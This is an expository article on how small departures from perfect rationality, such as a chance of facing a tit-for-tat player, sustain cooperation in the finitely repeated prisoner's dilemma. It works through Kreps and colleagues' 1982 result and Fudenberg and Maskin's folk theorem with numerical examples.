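# Small departures from perfect rationality as a source of cooperation in repeated games

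## Why perfectly rational players defect when the number of rounds is known

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if both act selfishly. It is game theory's standard model of failed cooperation, and is applied to cases such as two firms setting prices or two rival states setting arms budgets. Such players usually meet more than once, so each can punish the other's cheating in a later round. Even so, if both know exactly how many rounds they will play, and each is perfectly rational and knows the other is too, the theory predicts that they will never cooperate. Since the early 1980s, game theorists have shown that small departures from perfect rationality can sustain cooperation almost to the last round. The same question now arises for AI agents, which are also imperfectly rational.

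The puzzle about repetition is as old as the game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, an American military research institute, persuaded two colleagues in early 1950 to play such a game 100 times in a row. In theory, the two should have defected in every round, but they did not. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story that gave the game its name, in which a prosecutor invites each of two prisoners to confess and so convict the other. A prisoner who stays silent is cooperating with the other prisoner, and one who confesses is defecting.

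### The game played once

The players repeat a single game, called the stage game. Its payoffs follow *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982). The running example uses a = 1.5 and b = −1. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | b (−1) |
| Defect | a (1.5) | 0 |

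Here a and b can be any numbers with a above 1, b below 0 and a + b below 2. Without the last condition, the players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating. In the running example, each player gets 0.5 from two rounds of turn-taking and 2 from two rounds of cooperation.

A player scores 0.5 more by defecting than by cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 1 more if the other defects, so a player who cares only about these payoffs defects whatever the other does. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Each player gets 0, though each would have got 1 if both had cooperated.

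### Working backwards from the last round

A strategy in a repeated game specifies a move for the first round and for every history that could follow. Two rounds give each player 32 strategies, because there are two opening moves and sixteen ways of responding to the four possible results of the first round. For five rounds the count exceeds two billion, as Rasmusen (2005) points out in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*. Nobody can solve the game by listing them all, but backward induction makes the list unnecessary. It solves the last round first, then works back through the earlier rounds, treating later play as settled.

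Suppose the running example lasts three rounds. No round follows round 3, and the payoffs from rounds 1 and 2 are already fixed. Round 3 is therefore the same as playing the stage game once, so both players defect and each gets 0.

In round 2, each player can foresee that both will defect in round 3 and get 0 whatever happens now. Only the payoffs of round 2 therefore count, and defection again gives the higher one, 1.5 rather than 1 if the other player cooperates and 0 rather than −1 if the other defects. Promising to reward cooperation now by cooperating in round 3 doesn't change this. Keeping the promise would reduce the player's payoff by at least 0.5 and gain nothing, so the other player has no reason to believe it. Threatening to punish defection by defecting in round 3 doesn't help either, because both players will defect then anyway.

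Round 1 then stands to round 2 as round 2 stood to round 3. Both defect, and each player's total is 0.

The argument extends to any number of rounds, N. If the players will defect in all of the last n rounds, whatever has happened before, then a move in the round before those cannot affect them. Each player therefore maximises the immediate payoff and defects in that round too. Since the players defect in the last round, they also defect in the last two, the last three, and so on up to all N. Each player gets 0 from the whole game, whereas full cooperation would have given each of them N, or 100 in a game of 100 rounds, even though no single defection gains a player more than 1. Kreps and his co-authors call the outcome "clearly and dramatically inefficient".

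### What happens and what the players plan

The claim here about the moves the players actually make is easy to confuse with the claim about what they would do after histories that never occur.

In every Nash equilibrium of the finite game, both players defect in every round of actual play. Suppose an equilibrium included some cooperation, and consider the last round in which anyone cooperates. A player who cooperates in that round could instead defect from then until the end. This would raise her payoff in that round, because defection always gives the higher payoff within a round. She would lose nothing in later rounds, because she got 0 from each of them when both players defected, and a player who defects never gets less than 0, whatever the other does. She would therefore gain by changing her strategy, so the original strategies were not an equilibrium.

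The players' strategies may still include cooperation. The lecture notes *Repeated Games* give a two-round example in which each player defects in round 1 and cooperates in round 2 only if both cooperated in round 1. A player who instead cooperates in round 1 loses 1 and gains nothing in return, because the other player defects in both rounds. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, with mutual defection as its outcome. But the plan for round 2 is a bad one, because if both players did cooperate in round 1, each would gain 0.5 by defecting in round 2.

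Subgame perfection rules such plans out. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if its strategies remain a Nash equilibrium in the rest of the game after every possible history, including histories they would never produce. In the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round, whatever has happened before. An observer would see the same moves in this equilibrium as in the other Nash equilibria. They differ only in how a player would respond to an unexpected move, and much of the later theory depends on such moves.

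Subgame perfection is too weak a test when a player does not know what kind of opponent she faces, because the rest of the game depends on a fact hidden from her. Theorists then use sequential equilibrium, which requires each player's plan to be optimal from every point on, given her beliefs at that point. She must also revise those beliefs by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence) wherever the rule applies. It does not apply after a move that has zero probability in the equilibrium.

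### A very long game and an endless one

Backward induction starts from the last round, so it cannot be applied to a game that has none. To keep total payoffs finite in such a game, theorists usually multiply the payoff of each successive round by a further factor of δ, a number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor. It can represent either impatience or the probability that the game continues for another round.

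The simplest strategy that supports cooperation here is grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other defects once, then defects for ever. If both players use it in the running example, each gets 1 + δ + δ² + ... = 1/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 1.5 now and 0 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore at least as good when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.5, which means δ must be at least one third. For other payoffs the threshold is 1 − 1/a. The threat is also credible, provided that a player who has defected keeps defecting too, because defecting for ever is a best response to an opponent who will do the same. The pair of strategies is then subgame perfect.

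Tit-for-tat, a milder strategy, cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. If both players use it and are patient enough, neither has a reason to defect first, so it too forms a Nash equilibrium with itself. But as Rasmusen explains, it generally fails the stricter test. After one stray defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting for ever and average 0.25 a round in the running example. A patient player would rather ignore the defection and go back to 1 a round, so punishing it is not in that player's interest.

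The endless game has many equilibria besides cooperation. According to the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, any feasible payoffs can arise in equilibrium as long as each player gets more than the minimum that player can guarantee (here 0, by always defecting). Two players who cooperate in one round out of ten and defect in the other nine can be in equilibrium, and so can two who always defect. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that for two players the theorem also holds with subgame perfection. So an endless horizon makes cooperation possible, but the theory alone doesn't single it out as the likely outcome.

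If a game continues with probability one half after each round, it lasts only two rounds on average, yet grim trigger still sustains full cooperation, since cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1.5. But if the players know the game will last exactly a million rounds, they never cooperate in equilibrium. In the game of uncertain length, the prospects are the same after every round, so there is always enough expected future play for the threat of punishment to deter defection. In the million-round game, defection in the last round can't be punished, so both players defect then whatever happened before. This means defection in the second-to-last round can't be punished either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

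Finite length alone does not rule out cooperation. In *Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved a folk theorem for long finite games under weak conditions. The theorem does not cover the prisoner's dilemma because its stage game has only one equilibrium payoff. *Repeated Games* contains a stage game with two equilibria, one in which each player gets 5 and another in which each gets 2. A third outcome gives each player 10, but a player can get 12 by defecting from it. If the game is played twice, the players can aim for the 10 in the first round, then play the better equilibrium if both cooperated and the worse one if not. Cooperating gives a player 15 in total, compared with at most 14 from defecting. The punishment is credible because both possible second-round outcomes are equilibria of the stage game.

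Having no final round does not always make cooperation possible either. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) gives the example of an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 and the discount factor starts high but falls towards one half. If defecting on a cooperator pays 5, the only equilibrium payoff is 0, however patient the players are at first, but if it pays 4, the folk theorem holds. A stream of 2s discounted at one half is worth 4, so a temptation of 5 eventually outweighs everything that cooperation could still bring, and players who foresee this defect from the beginning. Benoît and Krishna conclude that one should look for a sufficient threat in the closing phase of the game. The finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma has no such threat, and any attempt to restore cooperation in it must supply one or remove the need for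 it.

### What the players must know about each other

A player's best strategy depends on what the other player does. Against tit-for-tat in the three-round example, always defecting earns 1.5, all of it in the first round, while cooperating twice and then defecting earns 3.5. Defecting from the start is therefore rational only for a player who expects the other to defect regardless, and the induction has to justify that expectation.

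To defect in the last round, a player only needs to be rational. To defect in the round before, she must also know that the other player is rational, since otherwise she could not be sure that her move won't affect his last one. One round earlier, she must also know that he knows she is rational. Each extra round adds a layer of knowledge, so a game of 100 rounds requires 99 layers. Common knowledge of rationality provides all of them, because it means that both players are rational, both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The induction also requires the payoffs and the number of rounds to be common knowledge.

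Whether even this is enough has been disputed, mostly in discussions of a simpler game called the centipede. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a version in which two players take turns removing one or two notes from a stack of one-dollar notes, and the game ends when somebody takes two or the stack runs out. With five notes, backward induction has the first player take two at once, leaving three unclaimed. If both players took one note at a time, they would finish with $3 and $2. The second player is supposed to reason that a rational opponent will take two on the next turn, but if the first player opens by taking one note, that opponent has already done what a rational player was supposed never to do. If the second player now doubts the opponent's rationality and takes only one, the first player can take two and finish with $3 instead of $2, so a seemingly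 irrational opening may be profitable because it looks irrational.

Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. (The repeated prisoner's dilemma is not strictly such a game, because its players move simultaneously, but it raises the same puzzle about surprises.) The economist Ken Binmore had denied this, arguing that rational players need not keep to the backward-induction plan once somebody has departed from it. He repeated the argument in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, a reply to Aumann. *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, by Balkenborg and Winter, identifies the assumption on which the result depends within Aumann's framework.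 Each player must know that the others will be rational at later decision points, but need not know that they were rational at earlier ones. On this reading, a player can watch any number of irrational moves and remain certain that the next will be rational. Binmore later granted, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" is suitably reinterpreted.

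Aumann's theorem is correct, then, but it assumes that players have knowledge no evidence can weaken, and few real players do. A player whose opponent has cooperated for fifty rounds will probably not be certain that the opponent will defect in the fifty-first.

### Four assumptions to relax

John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, saw several of the weak points early. In written comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment he distinguished a fixed number of rounds from an indefinite one, described what is now grim trigger, wrote of people playing an approximation to an equilibrium, and doubted that anyone could reason backwards through a hundred moves. Later theorists have relaxed four of the argument's assumptions, and each relaxation yields a different mechanism:

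- What the players know of each other. If one player gives a small probability to the other following a fixed rule, the other may gain by behaving as though he did. Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a slight chance of facing a tit-for-tat player is enough to confine defection to a limited number of rounds, however long the game.
- How complex their strategies can be. Defecting only in the last round requires some way of telling which round is the last, and a player with too little memory to count that far cannot carry out the plan.
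- How exactly they maximise. In the running example, a player who defects in the last round of an otherwise cooperative game gains 0.5. Over 100 rounds that is 0.005 a round, and someone who disregards gains of that size has no reason to take it.
- Whether they know the last round. If another round always remains likely enough, so does the prospect of punishment, and the induction has no fixed point from which to begin.

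## How a small chance of facing a tit-for-tat player sustains cooperation

In later experiments, as in Flood and Dresher's, people who played a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times often cooperated for at least part of the game. In 1982, Kreps and colleagues, later nicknamed the "gang of four", asked whether rational, self-interested players could behave this way if they were slightly unsure of each other.

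Their main model has two players, COL and ROW. COL is rational, and both players know it. ROW is probably rational too, but COL assigns probability q to his being able to play only tit-for-tat. A player who follows a fixed rule regardless of its payoff is called a commitment type. Tit-for-tat was a natural rule to choose because it is simple and had just won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournament, in which programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. ROW knows which kind of player he is, but COL can only watch his moves. His reputation is the probability she assigns at any moment to his being the tit-for-tat player.

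### A three-round example

Suppose the running example lasts three rounds and q is 0.6. A rational ROW who defects in round 1 gets 1.5 in that round, but COL then knows that he is rational, because a tit-for-tat player always begins by cooperating. Backward induction applies to the remaining two rounds, so both players defect to the end and ROW's total stays at 1.5.

If ROW cooperates in round 1 and defects in round 2, while COL cooperates in both, he gets 1 and then 1.5. COL then learns that he is not a tit-for-tat player, but only one round is left. He gets 0 in that round, so his total is 2.5. If he waited until round 3 to defect, he would get only 2, because COL defects in the last round whichever kind of player she faces.

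COL's best plan depends on how likely she thinks each of the two possibilities is. The table shows her total payoff from each of three plans, assuming that a rational ROW cooperates in round 1 and defects afterwards.

| COL's plan | Against tit-for-tat | Against a rational ROW | Expected total (q = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate twice, then defect | 3.5 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Cooperate once, then defect | 2.5 | 1 | 1.9 |
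| Defect throughout | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

No other plan does better than the one in the top row, so the two strategies are in equilibrium. Both players cooperate in round 1 even when both are rational. If ROW is rational, ROW exploits COL in round 2, but COL's total is then 0, no worse than she would get from mutual defection throughout.

If she cooperates in round 2, she loses 1 if ROW is rational (−1 instead of 0) and gains 1 if he plays tit-for-tat (1 and then 1.5, instead of 1.5 and then 0). So she cooperates in round 2 only if q is at least 0.5.

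When q is 0.45, the players can't sustain the same pattern. COL would defect in round 2, and a rational ROW who foresaw this would have no reason to cooperate in round 1. The players can still cooperate for part of the game, but they have to randomise. A rational ROW cooperates in round 1 with probability 9/11, so COL expects cooperation with probability 0.9. When she sees it, she raises her estimate that he is the tit-for-tat player from 0.45 to 0.45/0.9, or 0.5. She is then indifferent between cooperating and defecting in round 2, and cooperates with probability one third. This makes ROW indifferent in round 1, because cooperating earns him 1 + 1.5/3 = 1.5, the same as defecting at once. COL strictly prefers to cooperate in round 1, which gives her an expected 1.475, compared with 1.35 from defecting.

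ROW's reputation rises in this version because a rational ROW sometimes departs from tit-for-tat, so continuing to follow it is evidence that he is a tit-for-tat player. Longer games end in a similar way, but Kreps and his co-authors call the closing play very complex and do not solve for it. They prove instead that the amount of defection is limited in every sequential equilibrium, whatever the details of the last rounds.

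### The proof for a game of any length

A probability of 0.6 is large, but a much smaller one is enough in a long game, because COL's possible loss from trusting ROW stays the same while her possible gain grows with every round. Take 100 rounds and q = 0.1, and suppose that a rational ROW defects throughout, as backward induction implies. If COL also defects throughout, her expected payoff is 0.15, all of it from the chance of exploiting a tit-for-tat player once. If she instead cooperates until ROW defects or the last round arrives, and defects from then on, she gets 100.5 against a tit-for-tat player and −1 against a rational one. Her expected payoff is then 9.15, even though ROW is nine times as likely to be rational as to play tit-for-tat.

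The proof begins with the case where ROW makes a move that a tit-for-tat player would not make. His rationality then becomes common knowledge, and backward induction implies that both players get 0 in every remaining round. It follows that ROW always defects in the round after COL defects. A tit-for-tat player does so by rule, and a rational ROW does so because cooperating would reveal that he is rational, reducing his payoff in that round and gaining him nothing later.

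Suppose that n rounds remain, that ROW's reputation is q, and that COL cooperated in the previous round or the game is just starting. COL can cooperate until ROW defects and then defect for ever. Against a tit-for-tat player, this plan gives her n. Against a rational ROW, the worst case is that he defects at once, which gives her b in that round and at least 0 after that. The plan's expected total is therefore at least qn + (1 − q)b, which is more than qn + b because b is negative. In equilibrium COL does at least as well as she would with this plan, so her expected total is also more than qn + b.

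If COL defected in the previous round, ROW is about to defect in return. She can restore cooperation by cooperating while he defects, which gives her a payoff of b for that round and leaves n − 1 rounds. In this case she can expect at least q(n − 1) + 2b.

A rational ROW can secure nearly as much as COL by imitating tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. COL can exploit him once, but he then defects until she cooperates again, and in that round he gains the same advantage over her. Their totals can therefore differ by at most a − b, which is 2.5 in the running example. Kreps and his co-authors show that COL does no worse when a rational ROW imitates tit-for-tat than when he follows his equilibrium plan, so the lower limits on her payoff still apply. Subtracting a − b from the smaller limit shows that ROW can expect at least q(n − 1) + 3b − a.

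It remains to compare this with what he gets by giving himself away. Suppose COL has just cooperated and ROW is thinking of defecting. Defecting brings him at most a in this round and 0 in all the others. If he cooperates, he gets at worst b in this round, and then, with n − 1 rounds left, at least q(n − 2) + 3b − a. (His reputation cannot have fallen in the meantime, because a move that tit-for-tat would also make either leaves it unchanged or raises it.) Cooperating is therefore better whenever

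b + q(n − 2) + 3b − a > a, which means n > (2a − 4b + 2q)/q.

A rational ROW is certain to play as a tit-for-tat player would as long as the number of rounds left is above a threshold. In the running example, the threshold is 7/q + 2, which is 72 rounds for q = 0.1 and 702 for q = 0.01. With 73 rounds left and q = 0.1, for instance, defecting earns ROW at most 1.5, while cooperating earns him at least −1 + 7.1 − 4.5 = 1.6.

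### How much cooperation the theorem guarantees

COL can expect far more once she can count on ROW to copy her moves for most of the game. In a game of 1,000 rounds with q = 0.1, her original guarantee, qN + b, was only 99. Now ROW is certain to cooperate as long as she does, until 72 rounds remain. If she cooperates until he defects, she gets 1 in each of the first 928 rounds and loses at most 1 afterwards, so she can secure 927.

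This limits how often she can defect. Each early defection lowers her payoff by at least 1 compared with unbroken cooperation. For example, if she defects once and then returns to cooperating, she gets 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 from two rounds that would otherwise have brought her 2. With more than about 73 early defections, she would get less than the 927 she could have had. ROW responds to each one by defecting in the next round, so these defections take up at most 146 rounds, and both players may defect in the last 72. By this estimate, one or both players defect in no more than about 220 rounds.

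The limit on the number of rounds with defection does not depend on the length of the game, which is the central result of Kreps and colleagues. If the game is extended from 1,000 rounds to a million, all the added rounds are cooperative. For any q above zero, however small, the share of rounds in which both players cooperate therefore approaches 100 per cent as the game gets longer. Under full common knowledge of rationality, that share is zero at every length.

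Most of the early defections in this count serve no purpose, and setting aside Pareto-dominated equilibria excludes them. One equilibrium Pareto-dominates another if it is better for at least one player and worse for neither. If an equilibrium contains an early defection, both players would gain if they skipped it and carried on as if it had never been part of the plan. In the remaining equilibria, neither player defects while the number of rounds left exceeds the threshold by more than one. The table shows the result for the running example.

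| q | Threshold (rounds left) | Fully cooperative rounds guaranteed in 1,000 | Guaranteed in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 13.7 | 986 | 9,986 |
| 0.1 | 72 | 927 | 9,927 |
| 0.01 | 702 | 297 | 9,297 |
| 0.001 | 7,002 | none | 2,997 |

The minimum game length for which the theorem guarantees any cooperation is roughly inversely proportional to q, the probability of facing a tit-for-tat player. If q is ten times smaller, the game must be about ten times longer. When q is one in a hundred, a game of 100 rounds is too short for the theorem to guarantee any cooperation.

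Such players may still cooperate at the start, because the thresholds are only upper limits on how long defection can last, and Kreps and his co-authors say that they are loose. They give the case of q = 1, where COL is certain that she faces tit-for-tat. She should then defect only in the last round, but their formula rules out defection only while more than ten rounds remain. The limit is similarly loose in the three-round example, where q = 0.6. The proof guarantees that a rational ROW imitates tit-for-tat when at least 14 rounds remain, but he already does so with three.

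### Why COL is not fooled

If imitating tit-for-tat is ROW's equilibrium strategy, COL knows that it is. She therefore expects cooperation from a rational ROW as much as from a genuine tit-for-tat player, so his cooperation gives her no information about which one she has met. With q = 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, she can watch ROW cooperate 900 times in a row and still assign a probability of exactly 0.1 to his being the tit-for-tat player. ROW therefore does not deceive COL by imitating tit-for-tat. Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, first describe COL as "gradually" becoming convinced that he is a tit-for-tat player, but correct this in a footnote.

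She cooperates anyway, because for most of the game it makes no difference to her whether ROW is really a tit-for-tat player. A rational ROW who is certain to keep imitating tit-for-tat rewards and punishes her just as a real one would. The two behave differently only in the closing rounds, so her estimate of the chance that ROW is the real one doesn't change until then. Even then she makes no systematic mistake. In the three-round example with q = 0.45, her estimate rises to 0.5 nine times in ten and falls to 0 one time in ten, so on average it stays at 0.45.

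Aumann and Sorin restate the reasoning as a proof by contradiction. Suppose there were an equilibrium with little cooperation. A rational ROW's strategy in it could not be close to tit-for-tat, because COL's best reply would then be to cooperate, and the outcome would be cooperative. COL could therefore easily tell him apart from a real tit-for-tat player, with whom she would want to cooperate. But then a rational ROW could do better by imitating one, which contradicts the assumption that this was an equilibrium.

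The 100-round game with q = 0.1 shows how large that incentive would be. If rational ROWs always defected, COL would conclude from one cooperative move in round 1 that she had met a tit-for-tat player. She would cooperate in round 1, as the earlier calculation showed, and if ROW did too, she would continue through round 99. A rational ROW who cooperated for 98 rounds and defected in round 99 would therefore collect 99.5, compared with 1.5 if he defected at once. Because each rational ROW could gain this much by imitating tit-for-tat, a population in which none of them do so is not in equilibrium.

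### When both players know that ROW is rational

Cooperation can be sustained even when COL knows that ROW is rational. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which she knows this but ROW is not sure that she does. Their model has three possible states of the world. In the first, ROW can play only tit-for-tat, and COL is unsure whether he is rational. In the second, ROW is rational, and COL is equally unsure. In the third, ROW is rational and COL has found out. ROW always knows whether he is rational, but when he is, he does not know whether COL has found out.

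Suppose, for illustration, that the probability is 0.001 that ROW is the tit-for-tat player, 0.009 that he is rational but COL is unsure of it, and 0.99 that he is rational and COL knows it. A rational ROW then gives a probability of about 0.009 to COL being unsure, and if she is, she gives a probability of 0.1 to his being the tit-for-tat player. If the game is long enough, this gives him a reason to imitate tit-for-tat until near the end, in case the imitation fools her. Even if COL knows he is rational, she gains by letting him think the imitation may be working, since she too prefers cooperation to what would follow if she revealed what she knew. According to the paper, the main conclusions of the original model still hold.

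Adding a fourth state moves the uncertainty up a level. In this state, ROW is rational, COL knows this, and ROW knows that she knows, but COL is not sure that ROW knows that she knows. ROW keeps up his pretence even though he is certain it does not deceive COL, because he expects her to act as though it did. She does so because she hopes he does not know that she knows he is rational. The same step can be repeated without end, and at each level the players cooperate until the closing rounds of a sufficiently long game.

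Such remote doubts matter because backward induction needs another layer of knowledge for each round it works back. If the players' knowledge of each other's rationality stops after ten layers, the argument establishes defection in the last eleven rounds but doesn't settle what happens earlier. In a long game, knowing only that the opponent is rational therefore does little to rule out cooperation.

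### When the doubt concerns what a player enjoys

No set of stage-game payoffs, added up over the rounds, would make a rational player follow tit-for-tat after every history. A tit-for-tat player must therefore either care about the pattern of play across rounds or be unable to play any other strategy. According to a footnote in the paper, he could instead be given payoffs that make tit-for-tat his best strategy in all circumstances, with the same results and a slightly longer proof, but those payoffs would also depend on the whole pattern of play and not on each round separately.

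They therefore tried a more ordinary kind of doubt, in which every player maximises the sum of his or her stage-game payoffs, but each thinks there is a small probability that the other enjoys mutual cooperation. For a player who enjoys it, a is below 1, so defecting on a cooperator gives a lower payoff than cooperating with one. Such a player still prefers to defect if he or she expects defection, because being exploited gives the same low payoff as it does to any other player.

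In a two-round example, a is 0.5 for a player who enjoys cooperation and 1.5 for a selfish one, b is −1 for both, and each player thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the other enjoys cooperation. (The probability has to be high because the game is so short.) Both players cooperate in round 1. In round 2, players who enjoy cooperation cooperate again and selfish players defect, unless someone defected in round 1, in which case both defect. A selfish player therefore gets 1 in round 1 and an expected 0.7 × 1.5 in round 2, a total of 2.05, compared with 1.5 from defecting at once. A player who enjoys cooperation expects 1 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.4, compared with 0.5 from defecting at once, and in round 2 she still does slightly better by cooperating (0.4) than by defecting (0.35).

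In a long game, a small probability of facing a tit-for-tat player is enough to sustain cooperation. Kreps and colleagues state that there is a sequential equilibrium in which both sides cooperate until the last few rounds and each takes any defection as a sure sign that the other is selfish. They omit the details, which are complicated. In a continuous-time version of the model, there is an equilibrium in which both sides cooperate until the end.

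This kind of doubt supports cooperation less well than a possible tit-for-tat player does, partly because each player must be unsure of the other's tastes. Suppose both players know that ROW is selfish, and only COL's tastes are in question. ROW will defect in the last round. COL foresees this and will defect too, even if she enjoys mutual cooperation, since she would rather have 0 than −1. Both therefore defect in the last round whatever ROW believes about her, and cooperation unravels back to the first round, just as it does without any doubt. A tit-for-tat player stops the unravelling because he doesn't look ahead. He cooperates in the last round if COL cooperated in the one before, whatever he expects her to do next.

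"Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma" treats the other weakness as more important. Every equilibrium of a long game is mostly cooperative when one player might be playing tit-for-tat, but doubt about tastes also allows equilibria in which long-run cooperation never starts. In the two-round example, everyone can defect in both rounds, and then even a player who enjoys cooperation has no reason to try it, because she would be cooperating alone. This remains true if both players are certain that the other enjoys cooperation, since each cooperates only if she expects the other to. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, such a player will cooperate in a single round only if she thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do so. Sensible players would arguably settle on the equilibrium that is better for both, but the model doesn't guarantee that they will.

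Thirty years later, Weinstein and Yildiz (2012) found in *Reputation without Commitment in Finitely-Repeated Games* that doubt about stage-game payoffs can do more than this model implies. They start from the same difficulty. Changing one player's stage-game payoffs can produce a player committed to cooperating in every round, or one committed to defecting in every round. Neither helps in the prisoner's dilemma, because a rational opponent defects on both, so a player gains nothing by imitating them.

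They get round this by making the player's beliefs unusual as well. For any fixed plan, including tit-for-tat, they construct a "twin", a player who is free to make any move and maximises the sum of his stage-game payoffs, but whose beliefs make that plan his only reasonable one. The twin does not know his own payoffs. He also believes that his choices will noticeably affect them only if he is facing one of a few rare kinds of opponent. He thinks this is unlikely, but he plans for it because his choices hardly matter otherwise. If twins replace the tit-for-tat players of the 1982 model, the rational ROW and COL are in the same position as before, and the theorem still holds even though no player is bound to a rule.

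The construction meets the objection that the theorem depends on a "crazy" player, the literature's term for a commitment type, but the twin is harder to imagine than a person or firm that plays tit-for-tat out of habit. The twin's beliefs are intricate, and describing them takes many additional player types, especially in a long game. Weinstein and Yildiz themselves acknowledge as a limitation that the twin does not know his own payoffs.

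They also prove that if everyone knows the stage-game payoffs are close enough to those of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the only sequential equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round, however long the game. So a small chance that a player is very different from the selfish maximiser of the theory can restore cooperation, but certainty that his payoffs are only slightly different cannot. The difference must also be of a suitable kind, since, as Aumann and Sorin remark, tit-for-tat is both an input and an output of the 1982 theorem.

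## Why the kind of irrationality matters more than the amount

In the 1982 model, the only rule a player might be committed to is tit-for-tat. Fudenberg and Maskin considered other rules and found that a slight chance of irrationality can support almost any outcome. For any payoffs that the folk theorem allows in an infinitely repeated game, there is a commitment type that produces approximately those payoffs in a long finite game, even if the probability of meeting that type is arbitrarily small.

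Models like the 1982 one seemed to have an advantage over endlessly repeated games because they had far fewer equilibria. According to Fudenberg and Maskin, that advantage disappears once the modeler can choose the type of irrationality. By varying it, they could reproduce the whole range of equilibrium payoffs of the endlessly repeated game.

### How the choice of type fixes the outcome

The simpler version of their theorem starts from any plan of play that gives each player a higher payoff than some equilibrium of the stage game. Each player is "sane" with probability 1 − q and "crazy" in one particular way with probability q. A crazy player follows the plan as long as everyone else has. After any departure, he plays that equilibrium until the end, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defecting in every remaining round.

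If a player departs from the plan, the others conclude that he is sane, and everyone plays the stage-game equilibrium from then on. A departure therefore brings at most one good round. A player who keeps to the plan until someone else departs gets the planned payoff in every remaining round if the other player is crazy. If the other player is sane, the worst outcome is one bad round followed by the stage-game equilibrium. The possible loss is fixed, while the possible gain grows with the number of rounds left. So for any q above zero, sane players keep to the plan until some fixed number of rounds from the end. COL trusts ROW in the 1982 model for the same reason, but here the plan can be almost anything.

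### Cooperating in one round out of ten

Suppose the plan in the running example is to cooperate in rounds 10, 20, 30 and so on, and defect in all others. A crazy player follows this plan until someone departs from it, then defects forever. Each player assigns a probability of 0.1 to the other being crazy. The game lasts 1,000 rounds, so the plan has 100 cooperative rounds.

If a sane player defects in a cooperative round with k such rounds left, including this one, she gets at most 1.5 now and 0 afterwards. If she keeps to the plan, she gets k from a crazy opponent and at worst −1 from a sane one, so she can expect at least 0.1k − 0.9. Keeping to the plan is better whenever k is above 24. Both players are therefore certain to cooperate in the first 76 cooperative rounds, the last of which is round 760. Neither can end up with more than 100.5, which requires 99 rounds of cooperation and one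 successful defection in round 1,000.

The players can't improve on this by cooperating in the other rounds. A player who cooperates in round 1 shows that he is sane. A crazy opponent will then defect for ever, and so will a sane one, since backward induction applies again between sane players. He loses at least 0.5 in round 1 and gains nothing later. Because this is true of every round in which the plan calls for defection, no sequential equilibrium of this game contains more cooperation than the plan does. In the 1982 model, with the same stage game, q and 1,000 rounds, COL could be sure of 927.

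The next table compares the two rules in a game of a million rounds. (The figures for tit-for-tat set aside Pareto-dominated equilibria, as before.)

| Rule the other player may be following | Cooperative rounds guaranteed, q = 0.1 | Cooperative rounds guaranteed, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 999,927 | 999,297 |
| Cooperate in every tenth round | 99,976 | 99,751 |

Making the irrational type ten times rarer reduces guaranteed cooperation by a few hundred rounds, while changing the type reduces it by about 900,000. The amount of irrationality matters more in short games. With 1,000 rounds and q = 0.01, for example, the argument no longer guarantees any cooperation under the one-in-ten plan, because a sane player needs at least 250 cooperative rounds ahead of her.

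A plan can also be unfair. Suppose COL cooperates in every round and ROW in only three of every five. ROW then averages 1.2 a round and COL 0.2. COL still does better than the 0 she would get from mutual defection, so in a long enough game she goes along with it.

### Harsher punishments and convenient beliefs

In the prisoner's dilemma, the simple crazy type is enough to support every outcome the folk theorem allows, because defecting already holds the other player to the lowest payoff anyone can impose. In many other games, players can push each other's payoffs below those of any stage-game equilibrium, and the threat of doing so supports further outcomes in the folk theorem. In a finite game, however, such punishments unravel from the last round. Fudenberg and Maskin's main theorem, for two players, solves this problem by dividing the game into three phases.

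For most of the game, if either player departs from the plan, both punish each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to it. In a short middle phase, they finish any punishment already under way but do not react to new departures. In the last phase, a crazy player punishes his opponent until the end if she alone departed from the plan in the middle phase. Otherwise, he plays a stage-game equilibrium. She can't rule out that he is crazy, so she keeps to the plan in the middle phase if the last phase is long enough. The lengths of these last two phases do not depend on the length of the game, so they take up a smaller share of a longer game.

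The proof also depends on what players believe after a move that nobody should have made. Fudenberg and Maskin assume that a player who departs from the plan in the middle phase convinces his opponent that he is crazy, and they point out that the theorem fails if she concludes instead that he is sane. Kreps objected that crazy players are the ones who like following the plan, so a departure looks more like a sane player's move. Fudenberg and Maskin responded with a version in which the crazy player occasionally makes each of the other possible moves in the middle phase, so a departure does show that he is crazy. This removes the objection but requires specifying the crazy player's mistakes as well as his rule.

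### A theorem that lets in many types

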